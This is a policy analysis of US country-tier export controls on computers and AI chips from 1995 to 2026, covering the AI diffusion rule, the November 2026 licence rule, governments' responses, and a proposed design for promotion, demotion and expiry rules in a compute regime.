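The first argument for promotion rules is that they strengthen a government's incentive to improve its export controls. Suppose better controls would impose a burden of 40 units on a government and promotion would be worth 100. In the external incentives model, the government will act only if it believes better controls raise its chance of promotion by more than 0.4. If it thinks alliances and investments decide most cases, it might put the increase at 0.1. The expected benefit is then only 10 units,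 so it leaves its controls as they are. This also hurts the United States, which wanted better controls for its own security.

Rules would also make favouritism easier to detect. BIS's published reasons mix the safe handling of goods with political and commercial ties, so a government that wasn't moved up when the Emirates were can plausibly believe either that its controls are too weak or that it has invested too little in America.

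The argument from speed applies mainly to demotion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may need to withdraw access within days but seldom has to grant it that quickly, so it could keep emergency powers to demote countries while publishing what they must do to rise. The threat of demotion would also be more useful if countries knew what triggered it. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warned that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls. That ground is related to the risk, but governments cannot tell from the warning how much evasion BIS would treat as tolerance.

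Secret intelligence is a better reason to keep some discretion over promotion. BIS could publish the requirements for customs inspections, company checks and cooperation with investigators, and reserve the right to refuse a country on security grounds. If BIS used that right freely, however, meeting the requirements could count for little. Published standards have also failed before. The Cold War law required presidents to certify countries with good export controls, but they certified none, and US restrictions on exports to those countries continued.

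## United States limits on computing power by country, 1995 to 2026

The United States has twice sorted countries into tiers according to how much computing power their buyers could import, first for high-performance computers in 1995 and then for AI chips in January 2025. In November 2026 it abolished the AI tiers and began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which had reached the top tier for computers by 2001.

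### The computer tiers of 1995

President Bill Clinton announced four country tiers for computer exports in October 1995. Officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and set the speed above which an exporter needed an individual licence.

| Tier | Main members in 1995 | Individual licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | No |
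| 2 | Most of Latin America and South-East Asia, South Korea, South Africa, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, most of the Middle East | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Yes, and officials almost always refused |

A country could gain access by moving up a tier. In July 1999 Clinton moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to the top tier. The three European countries had joined NATO that March, and Brazil had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before. Romania rose from the third tier to the second in 2000. In January 2001, days before leaving office, Clinton merged the top two tiers, which promoted every country still in the second tier regardless of its record.

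A country could also gain access to faster computers without changing tiers, because the limits kept rising. For civilian buyers in the third tier, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1995 to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. China never left that tier, but by 2002 its civilian buyers could get machines 27 times as fast as in 1995 without an individual licence. Ordinary commercial computers were improving so quickly that the old limits would soon have restricted office equipment.

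Congress slowed this loosening after American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Under the defence authorisation act for 1998, exporters had to give notice before shipping a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier, and officials had ten days to object. The president had to report to Congress and wait 180 days before raising that level, or 120 days before taking a country out of the tier. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about 26 per cent faster in 180 days, so a new limit was partly out of date when it took effect. In 2000 Congress cut the 180-day wait to 60 days.

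The president could add a country to the third tier immediately, but a promotion he proposed took effect after 120 days unless Congress passed a law to stop it. Inaction by Congress therefore favoured the lower-ranked country, whereas today a country in a restrictive export-control group stays there unless BIS acts.

The act also barred the president from removing recognised nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, which covered China and Russia. The same bar applied to countries that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose ratification was required for the nuclear test ban, which covered India, Israel and Pakistan. None of the five could have been removed by improving its customs controls, but the statute did state the reason.

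### The AI diffusion rule

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured partners | Canada, Britain, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand | No national cap |
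| Middle group | Most other countries | A national cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with exceptions |
| Barred group | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

BIS set the cap at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

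The cap left room for growth. Small orders did not count towards it. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) allowed a buyer to import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A government could also double its country's cap to about 100,000 H100s by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

The third way was for companies that met American security standards, which could apply to become "validated end users" with their own allocations. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists requirements on ownership, personnel, supply chains and cybersecurity, and states that chips sold to approved companies would not count against the national cap.

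Companies could apply for two kinds of approval. Universal status was open to companies based in the United States or a favoured country. It let them build in many countries, but they could place no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one middle-group country. National status was open to companies based anywhere outside the barred group and allowed up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country over two years. A middle-group country with a doubled cap and one company with national status could therefore have received about 420,000 H100-equivalents, more than eight times its basic cap.

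The cap was nevertheless stricter than the computer limits of the 1990s in that it applied to a country's running total. The old limits applied to each machine, so a country could import any number of computers below the line. The cap was also fixed through 2027, although demand for computing power was growing fast. BIS said the three-year plan would give industry predictability, but declined to set allocations for later years because security needs and the AI industry were changing. A government deciding whether to approve a large data centre, which takes years to build and pay for, could not know how much computing power its country would be allowed in 2028.

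### Could a middle-group country reach the top?

Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought that middle-group countries could improve their terms but could not reach the top group. The structure of the rule mostly supports this view. The main licence exception for the top group applied to a list of destinations. BIS could have amended that list at any time, as it amends its country groups, so the list was not closed, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty's list of nuclear-weapon states. But the rule set no criteria that a government could meet to join it.

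The list did not follow existing rankings either. BIS put India in the middle group, although it had promoted India to Country Group A:5 in 2018. Poland was also in the middle group, although it belonged to NATO, the European Union and all four export-control regimes and had been in the top computer tier since 1999. Taiwan belongs to none of those regimes and Ireland is not in NATO, but both were favoured partners. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and Ireland hosts many American data centres, so BIS probably considered a country's place in the industry as well as its alliances and export controls.

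The gap between the groups went beyond chip numbers, because a company's home country mattered wherever it built. Under the text in AGORA, a company headquartered outside the favoured countries could not use their exception, even for a data centre inside one of them. A Polish company building in Germany would have needed another authorisation, while a German company building there could have used the exception. Recipients also had to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside the favoured countries for training the most advanced closed AI models, unless BIS agreed.

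CSIS's view needs qualifying because the rule let companies earn better treatment by meeting published standards. National status would have given some middle-group countries as much computing power as they could use, and a government could have helped its companies qualify. But the access would have belonged to the companies, and for many countries the most likely applicants were American cloud providers. A ministry that wanted computing power for its own universities or start-ups might have had to rent it from those providers.

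### Reactions to a rule that BIS never enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. It did so amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The European Commission had complained on the day the rule was announced that it restricted some EU members and not others, although they share a single market.

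Malaysia, one of the fastest-growing locations for data centres, reacted more mildly. The day after publication, its deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, said the government would wait and see and talk to the incoming administration, according to The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia's existing data centres* (2025). The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* (2025) reports that in February he told parliament Malaysia was likely to be in the second tier and might find it harder to develop AI data centres. Free Malaysia Today's *US restrictions on AI chip exports to affect data centre development* (2025) also reports that the government planned to open markets for semiconductor products in South-East Asia, the Middle East and South America.

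The Commission's complaint suggests that a close ally may object most to being ranked below its neighbours, even if the cap would not have affected it for years. Malaysia's response suggests that a government which expects to negotiate has little reason to protest loudly. Both governments knew that a new president would take office within days, so they had little to lose by waiting, and their patience after the announcement is weak evidence of whether they would have tolerated the cap.

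No country reached its limit under the rule, so there is no evidence of whether states at their cap would have complied, smuggled chips or bought from China. It is also impossible to tell whether the offer of a doubled cap would have persuaded governments to improve their export controls. The decision of May 2025 is not proof that protests by lower-ranked states work, because chip companies were lobbying for the same result and the new administration had its own reasons to discard its predecessor's policy.

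Malaysia's conduct after May 2025 is more informative. Hurd's account predicts that a state which obeys out of fear will relax when enforcement weakens, but Malaysia tightened its controls. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring a permit for all exports, transshipments and transits of advanced American AI chips, with 30 days' notice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). The ministry said it wanted to close regulatory gaps while it considered adding the chips to its own control list.

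Fear of US restrictions may still better explain Malaysia's permit rule. Earlier that month, the press had reported that the United States was drafting chip restrictions aimed at Malaysia and Thailand. If Malaysia hoped to avoid them, the permit rule delayed them by 16 months at most.

### From order size to a new list

In March 2026 the press reported a draft rule that would have based the terms for buying chips on the size of the order, and the administration withdrew it the same month. Such a system classifies purchases more than countries. A buyer of 500 chips in Poland would face similar conditions to one in Germany, so the Polish government would have less reason to feel slighted. But a government with excellent customs controls would find it harder to win better terms for its companies, unless the rule gave credit for those controls.

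In mid-November 2026, BIS released the rule that finally replaced the tiers, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale took this unusual wording as a sign that American agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A foreign government that wants the rule changed therefore has to work out which agency to persuade.

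The rule formally rescinded the country tiers, the caps and the separate company route, and replaced them with two main controls on access to chips abroad.

The first control depends on who uses the chips rather than where they are, so it applies to data centres in every country, including both Norway and Thailand. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence to continue serving them.

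The control may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations, and that a bill to extend its authority had not become law.

The second control requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes all five countries as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In its summary of the rule, the bureau does not say how it measured the risk or how much a country would have to reduce it to reach a normal level.

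Recipients whose ultimate parent company is American do not need a licence if the exporter reports each month on what it shipped and to whom. The largest cloud companies are American, so the licence requirement falls mainly on local companies and those from third countries. Like the diffusion rule, it makes access depend partly on a company's nationality.

### Adding countries and removing them

The commerce secretary can add a country to the five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require a vote, a hearing for the country or a waiting period like the one Congress imposed on promotions in 1997. Descriptions of this power published by BIS and law firms, including A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), cover adding countries but mention no procedure for removing one. The requirement has no announced end date,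 so the five countries stay on the list unless BIS amends the rule to remove them.

BIS accepted comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the five governments could formally object, but only after the requirement had taken effect. The diffusion rule drew 67 comments (BIS 2025).

The rule does set out what officials should consider when an exporter applies for a licence. National Law Review (2026) lists three factors:

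- the effect on American national security and foreign policy
- how effective the destination's export controls are
- how well the destination coordinates with BIS on enforcement

The second and third factors are within a government's control and relate directly to the risk of diversion. When the Emirates were promoted in July 2026, by contrast, BIS also cited investment in the United States and help against Iran. Indonesia could hire customs inspectors and give BIS's officers access to its data centres, and then expect more of its companies' licence applications to succeed, though the companies would still need licences. But BIS has published no score, so Indonesia could not tell how much improvement would be enough. The five can therefore improve their terms without changing their rank, much like the middle group under CSIS's reading of the diffusion rule.

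### Lower-ranked countries with easier terms

Before November, exporters needed licences for advanced chips bound for about 40 countries, and the five additions bring the number to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Most of the original 40 are in the restrictive Country Groups D:1 and D:4, yet BIS reviews applications for many of them more favourably than those for the five new ones.

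| | The five countries | D:1 and D:4 countries not under an arms embargo | Countries under an arms embargo, and Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| How BIS reviews applications | Case by case | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial, apart from some less powerful chips for China and Macau |
| American-owned recipients | No licence if the exporter reports monthly | Licence needed | Licence needed |

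Under a presumption of approval, officials need a reason to refuse a licence, whereas case-by-case review carries no presumption either way. A Vietnamese company applying for 2,000 chips therefore has a better formal position than a Singaporean company applying for the same number, even though Singapore is in A:6, a more favoured group than Vietnam's D:1.

BIS may have made this reversal because Singapore and Malaysia handle far more AI servers than most D:1 countries, so more could be diverted, and because the country groups reflect wider concerns than the risk of chips reaching China. The American exemption also reduces the disadvantage, since Microsoft, for example, could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but would need one in Vietnam. Whether the five countries are worse off overall depends on who is building there and how BIS decides the cases. BIS had published no figures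 on its decisions by early December.

The reversal still weakens the incentive to seek promotion. If Vietnam left D:1 and D:3, its companies would no longer need licences for advanced chips, but the commerce secretary could then designate it a diversion risk and move its applications from a presumption of approval to case-by-case review. Promotion in one American ranking does not protect a country from a low place in another, as India found in January 2025.

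### Singapore and Malaysia respond

Singapore's government began by assessing the impact, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, then said the government would work to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses and was talking to American officials about how they would apply the rule. She did not publicly reject Singapore's listing, but described an investigation that casts doubt on the idea that Singapore had been lax.

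The case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of making false declarations about servers. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Teo said that Singapore began investigating the company on its own in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested. Singapore then sought information from Supermicro, the American company it believes was involved in the server transactions, but received very little and told American officials about the difficulty. BIS considers cooperation on enforcement, among other factors, when it reviews licences, but Teo's account suggests that the American side can also fail to cooperate.

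Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States to clarify its restrictions on AI chips and said his ministry would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia was also investigating claims that companies had re-exported chips. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview on 25 November. He expected the two governments to find common ground.

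Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment that it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that in the worst case the restrictions could lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Amir played down the danger, saying that Western companies dominate the largest data centres and use them mainly for their own needs.

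Neither government threatened to stop cooperating or to turn to Chinese suppliers. Their restraint is poor evidence that they accept the listing, because both depend on American chips and investment, and both were negotiating over how BIS would apply the rule. Both also responded within about two weeks. Brazil has a larger domestic market and a smaller share of its economy tied to American data centres, so it may respond differently.

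On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysian officials did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips. He had asked the United States for a list of the companies so that customs officers could record the equipment and check whether anyone shipped it on, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. His admission supports BIS's concern about diversion. It also shows a gap in Malaysia's 2025 permit rule, which covers chips leaving the country or passing through it, because inspectors who do not know that a server arrived are unlikely to notice that it has left.

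BIS will soon have much of the information that Malaysia lacks. Exporters must name the recipients of exempt shipments in their monthly reports, and licence applications will identify most other recipients. If BIS shares those names, Malaysian customs can start tracking the chips, and Malaysia's companies will have a better case when they apply for licences. Otherwise, BIS will be judging Malaysia's enforcement without providing the records Malaysia needs to improve it.

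## How a compute regime could write promotion and expiry rules

The United States imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia and Brazil in November 2026, and there are no published conditions they could meet to have it lifted. Think tanks, researchers and one AI company have proposed other ways of deciding which countries get advanced chips. Most focus on who should get more, and few deal with demotion or an end date.

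### What the proposals offer

The main proposals for American rules date from the spring and summer of 2025, around the time the Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion rule and its three tiers. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recommended openly telling governments in the middle tier that they could reach the top tier as part of a deal with Washington. It advised against specifying the reforms they would need, so that American negotiators kept their leverage.

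With terms this vague, a government has little reason to start reforming before the talks begin. Negotiators also have limited time. The Carnegie Endowment itself pointed out that American officials took months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and it warned against negotiating dozens of deals at once. Published criteria would settle the routine questions, so negotiators could spend their time on the hard ones.

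Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) came closer to a list of criteria. Anthropic, an American AI developer, wanted countries with robust data-centre security and technology controls to be able to change tiers. A country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Under the agreement, its government would align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic did not explain how to measure "robust". It also had a commercial interest, since it is one of the American AI developers it described as short of computing power.

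Two think tanks put more weight on restriction. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) favoured easy access to small quantities of chips, but cap-like limits on states that could overtake the United States, such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended strict import limits for any country, allies included, that fails to uphold American export controls. Under that rule, a favoured partner could lose access through poor enforcement, so Germany as well as Malaysia would have a reason to keep its customs controls working.

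Proposals for an international regime mostly divide states into members and non-members. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests that the United States and its allies open membership to most states willing to regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits and keep chips from outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares such a club with the FATF. A club is simple to explain, but a state that meets four of five conditions gets nothing, and expulsion is too severe a penalty for a minor breach.

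| Proposal | Promotion | Demotion | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | Possible through a deal, on unpublished terms | None in its list of changes | None in its list of changes |
| Anthropic | For secure data centres and technology controls | None | None |
| CNAS | Not among its five objectives | Not among its five objectives | Not among its five objectives |
| IAPS | Not among its three objectives | Strict import limits for states that do not uphold American controls | Not among its three objectives |
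| O'Keefe | Admission for most states that accept the commitments | Expulsion | No end date in the plan for running the regime |

Recent treaty drafts would limit AI development by their own parties, so how those limits end matters more than promotion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would last indefinitely. A state wanting to leave would spend 12 months helping the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, preferred a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke surveyed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Leaving the criteria until later makes a treaty easier to sign, but governments would accept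 the limits without knowing what would lift them.

Finke also recommended only four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. That construction time matters for how often a tiered regime should review its placements. If the regime reviewed them every three years, as the UN does for the least developed countries, a government could build such a data centre and use it for more than two and a half years before its next review.

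### Criteria a government can meet

As Finke observes, a condition that captures the real risk is often hard to verify, and an easily verified one may miss it. Customs inspections, for example, are easy to count, but a government can double the number by opening crates that nobody suspects. The indicators below therefore measure results where possible. The percentages are illustrative.

| Criterion | Indicator | Who verifies it | How to game it |
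|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control law | A permit for every re-export and transit of advanced chips, and penalties in 90% of confirmed breaches within a year | Evaluators from other member states | Confirm very few breaches |
| Customs enforcement | Customs officers match 98% of the chips in suppliers' records to an import entry within 30 days | Inspectors with both sets of records | Copy the suppliers' records without opening the crates |
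| End-use inspections | Inspectors find or account for 99% of a random sample of chips | An international team that gives a few hours' notice | Move servers between sites or swap their labels |
| Data-centre security | Testers fail to reach protected systems, and operators fix any weakness within 60 days | Accredited testers from outside the host country | Secure one showcase site and steer the testers to it |
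| Ownership checks | Officials trace the real owner of 95% of test buyers | Inspectors posing as buyers | Hide behind nominee shareholders, or warn officials about the tests |
| Safety commitments | The national regulator has notice and test results for every AI training run above a set size | Regulators from other member states | Split a run between companies, or report only the favourable tests |

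The export-control law is the easiest of these to pass and probably the least informative. Countries on the FATF grey list usually changed their laws long before they convicted anyone powerful.

Customs enforcement also depends on the suppliers, as Malaysia found, because a customs service cannot match its entries to suppliers' records without access to them. A fair rule would suspend this test for any country whose suppliers have not shared their data.

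The host government may itself be the threat to a data centre's security. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) lists among the arguments for strict control the danger that a host state could use its physical access to steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Saudi agents stole information from inside Twitter in 2014 and 2015 without the help of a data centre on Saudi soil. A host government's own certificate is therefore weak evidence of security, and the testers need to come from elsewhere.

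Ownership checks have mattered more since November 2026, because the Bureau of Industry and Security now expects exporters and data centres to look for indirect Chinese ownership among their customers. The regime could use undercover buyers to test these checks, as *Global Shell Games* did. Firms in rich countries did badly in that study, so the regime would have to test its top tier as well.

Safety commitments are the hardest to turn into a test. O'Keefe acknowledged that the content of safety standards for the most advanced AI was still an open question. Safety commitments also address a different danger from chip smuggling, since a country with excellent customs controls is no more likely to let chips reach China because it lacks an AI law. A regime could reasonably require safety rules only of countries that want enough chips to train the most advanced models.

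A state should have to pass every test that applies to it. If the regime averaged the scores, a country with full marks on five criteria and none on inspections would score 83 per cent, even though nobody could confirm where its chips were.

### Alliances, investment and wealth

Governments can rewrite their laws and train their inspectors, but few could match the alliances and investment behind the United Arab Emirates' promotion in July 2026.

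The Carnegie Endowment suggested that Washington could ask India to lower trade barriers, switch from Russian to American oil and gas, and act against chip smuggling. Only the last request has much to do with the safety of the chips. India could reasonably regard the others as concessions for a trade deal.

Wealth can also count against a country, since it gives the Emirates the building capacity that worried CNAS. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that an agreement of May 2025 envisaged half a million advanced Nvidia chips a year for the Emirates, about ten times what the diffusion rule's basic cap allowed over three years. No reform can make a country less able to build data centres, so if the worry is size, the regime could set a separate limit on very large clusters without lowering the country's conduct score.

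Criteria based on conduct can also favour rich states, because customs databases and security tests are expensive. According to Egan, even BIS relied on early-2000s computer systems while its licensing workload doubled in a decade. A fund like the one under the Montreal Protocol could pay the extra cost for poorer states.

Some governments will insist on an alliance test anyway. They should publish it separately, as Congress did in the 1990s when it barred certain nuclear-armed states from leaving the third computer tier. An excluded state would lose its incentive to improve its customs service, but it would not spend years on reforms expecting them to bring promotion.

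### What a check of 300 chips can find

Suppose a country has 50,000 registered AI chips and 1 per cent of them, 500 chips, have disappeared. An inspector picks 300 at random from the register and asks to see each one. The chance that all 300 are in place is roughly:

0.99^300 = 0.049

The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. For a given percentage loss, that chance hardly depends on how many chips the country has. In a country with 500,000 chips, a sample of the same size would detect a 1 per cent loss just as reliably, but the loss would be 5,000 chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 500 chips there, the inspector would need to check about 3,000.

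The calculation assumes that the register is complete, that every chip is equally likely to be picked, that the inspector always recognises an absence, and that nobody moves chips during the check. The odds fall quickly when the conditions are less favourable:

| Situation | Chance of finding at least one missing chip |
|---|---|
| 1% missing, all assumptions hold | 95% |
| 1% missing, but dummies fool the inspector half the time | 78% |
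| Servers of eight chips go missing whole, and the inspector checks 38 random servers | 32% |
| 0.1% missing | 26% |

If thieves take whole servers, an inspector who checks all 304 chips in 38 servers has in effect made only 38 independent checks, although checking whole servers does save time.

Inspectors would also miss chips that smugglers diverted before anyone registered them. A chip can stay in its rack while a Chinese company uses it over the internet, which is why the November 2026 rule covers data centres that serve such customers wherever they are. Inspectors would need the operator's customer and usage records to detect this remote use.

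Some chips will be absent only because they have broken and been sent for repair. If exactly 1 per cent of an honest country's chips were away for repair, a rule that failed any country with more than three chips absent from a sample of 300 would fail it about 35 per cent of the time. Inspectors therefore need time to trace absent chips before the regime acts on the result.

### A cap that shrinks in relative terms

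A country's cap can become stricter even if the rule doesn't change. Suppose the world's leading cluster, a group of chips that works as one system, has the performance of 200,000 H100s and grows 2.5-fold each year. The table shows three caps over time, all starting at 50,000 H100-equivalents, with each cap's share of the leading cluster in brackets.

| Year | Leading cluster | Fixed cap | Cap that doubles yearly | Cap indexed to the leading cluster |
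|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 50,000 (25%) | 50,000 (25%) | 50,000 (25%) |
| 1 | 500,000 | 50,000 (10%) | 100,000 (20%) | 125,000 (25%) |
| 2 | 1,250,000 | 50,000 (4%) | 200,000 (16%) | 312,500 (25%) |
| 3 | 3,125,000 | 50,000 (1.6%) | 400,000 (12.8%) | 781,250 (25%) |

The result depends on the assumed growth rate. If the cluster only doubled each year, the fixed cap would fall to 3.1 per cent of the cluster's size after three years. Anthropic, citing the research group Epoch AI, reported in 2025 that American developers were increasing the computing power used to train their models fivefold each year. If the cluster grew at that rate, the cap would fall to 0.2 per cent, though training compute can grow faster than clusters because companies may also train for longer. At any of these rates, a fixed cap in effect demotes the country a little every year without anyone deciding to.

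A doubling schedule is easy to publish in advance, but the limit can rise too fast or too slowly. The Carnegie Endowment proposed one for small purchases without a licence. It would cut each company's limit from 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, then double it annually for three years. The limit would end at 2,400, above the original 1,700, although newer chips would by then have made each H100-equivalent cheaper and more ordinary.

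A cap indexed to the leading cluster preserves a country's relative position, but someone has to measure that cluster. Companies keep some details secret, and a supplier that wants a low cap has a reason to underestimate the cluster's capacity. The regime could publish an independent estimate each January and specify what happens if none appears. WTO members similarly set a fallback formula for calculating incomes under the export-subsidy rule.

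Keeping pace with the leader may also be the wrong aim. Egan reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years, so a model that needs 200,000 chips today would need about 8,800 for the same length of training, well within even the fixed cap. So a fixed cap can leave a country far behind the leader without keeping a particular dangerous ability out of its reach. Indexing the cap would bring that ability within reach sooner. If the regime is meant to prevent a specific danger, it needs rules on how people use the chips, whichever cap it chooses.

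### An illustrative specification

The clauses below assume an international regime with a council of 15 states. Eight of these states supply chips or essential parts of the chip supply chain, and the importing states elect the other seven. An independent inspectorate runs the tests. The three tiers are capped, verified and open. The numbers are examples of how the clauses would fit together, and negotiators might choose others.

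1. **Criteria.** The council publishes the indicators and thresholds. It gives 12 months' notice of any change, and a state that has already applied keeps the old thresholds for up to three years. Ten members can vote to shorten these periods if a new danger makes a threshold unsafe.
2. **Starting access.** A capped state can hold chips equal to 25 per cent of the leading cluster. The inspectorate updates the figure each January. If it publishes no estimate, the cap rises by half.
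3. **Partial benefits.** A state that passes the tests of its law and customs service gets licence decisions within 30 days. If it also passes two inspections six months apart, it enters the verified tier and its cap doubles. It enters the open tier, which has no cap, when it passes all six tests.
4. **Deadline.** The inspectorate reports within 180 days of a complete application, and the council has another 60 days to act.
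5. **Voting and default.** After a favourable report, promotion takes effect on the sixtieth day unless ten members vote to refuse it.
6. **Reasons.** A refusal names the unmet criterion or the security ground, and explains what the state could do about it. If the evidence is secret, the state gets a summary and the appeal panel sees the rest. The state can reapply after six months.
7. **Demotion.** The inspectorate must first find a published breach, such as refusing an inspection or failing to explain missing chips. The state has three months to correct it. Eight members can then move the state down one tier.
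8. **Emergencies.** Any supplier can suspend new shipments immediately for 60 days. The suspension then ends unless eight members vote to extend it, for no more than six months at a time.
9. **Appeal.** Three people from states outside the dispute decide within 90 days. They can reverse a decision that rests on a factual error or ignores the criteria. An emergency suspension continues while they consider it.
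10. **Expiry.** The caps end after four years unless ten members renew them. Each renewal runs from the old expiry date, even if the vote is late. Inspections, customs records and the ban on diversion continue.

A state that applied on 1 January 2028 would receive a report by 29 June. If the report was favourable, the state would receive either promotion or a written refusal by 28 August.

Under the ten-vote rule, the eight suppliers need the support of at least two importing states to refuse a qualified state or renew the caps. The rule also prevents one hostile neighbour from blocking a state, as Greece and Bulgaria each did to North Macedonia. Demotion needs only eight votes, so the suppliers could pass it alone, but it also requires a finding by the inspectorate. The threshold is lower because stopping shipments to a state that has become unsafe is more urgent.

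Penalties should also fit the breach. In its warning to countries that tolerate evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a downgrade as possible penalties, but does not match any of them to a particular breach. Under the specification, a first breach would bring a correction period and then the loss of one tier.

The United States would probably object most to the voting rules, because it can now change its own list without asking anyone. O'Keefe thought that allies might in time want formal procedures to check the unilateral impulses of stronger members, but Washington would not have to agree. BIS could adopt a less ambitious version without a treaty by publishing criteria, deadlines and reasons in its own regulations. It already has to answer companies in the Emirates on a timetable.

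The expiry clause carries the most risk. If ten members could not agree, the caps would end even for states that had never passed an inspection. Finke points out that companies expecting a limit to end could prepare beforehand to expand rapidly, and that the date would give lobbyists a common target. A state with a year left might also wait instead of reforming. Keeping the inspections and ordinary licences would reduce the harm, and the partial benefits would give states something to gain before the caps end. A supplier could still impose a similar cap under its own law, and a treaty ban on doing so would be hard to enforce against a government that cited national security.

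### Chips that nobody can recall

Promotion is hard to reverse once the chips have arrived. O'Keefe raised this danger about sharing computing power with members that might defect. Winter-Levy sets out the argument that a host government might even seize foreign-owned data centres if it thought a major breakthrough was near, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

Cutting off a state's chip supply would become somewhat more effective over time. Suppose a state reaches the verified tier, imports 100,000 H100-equivalents and is then cut off. With the growth rate assumed earlier, its stock would fall from 50 per cent of the leading cluster to 20 per cent after a year and 3.2 per cent after three. Broken chips would also be hard to replace. But better training methods would let the remaining chips do more each year, and a state that had stolen a finished model would not need to train one. The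 threat of a cut-off is therefore more useful against gradual backsliding than against a sudden seizure.

Suppliers could begin by renting out computing power from data centres in trusted countries, since they can end a rental in a day, and ship chips only after a period of good conduct. Many governments would see renting as a poor substitute, because they want data centres under their own law and do not want a foreign company to have the power to switch off their hospitals' or universities' systems.

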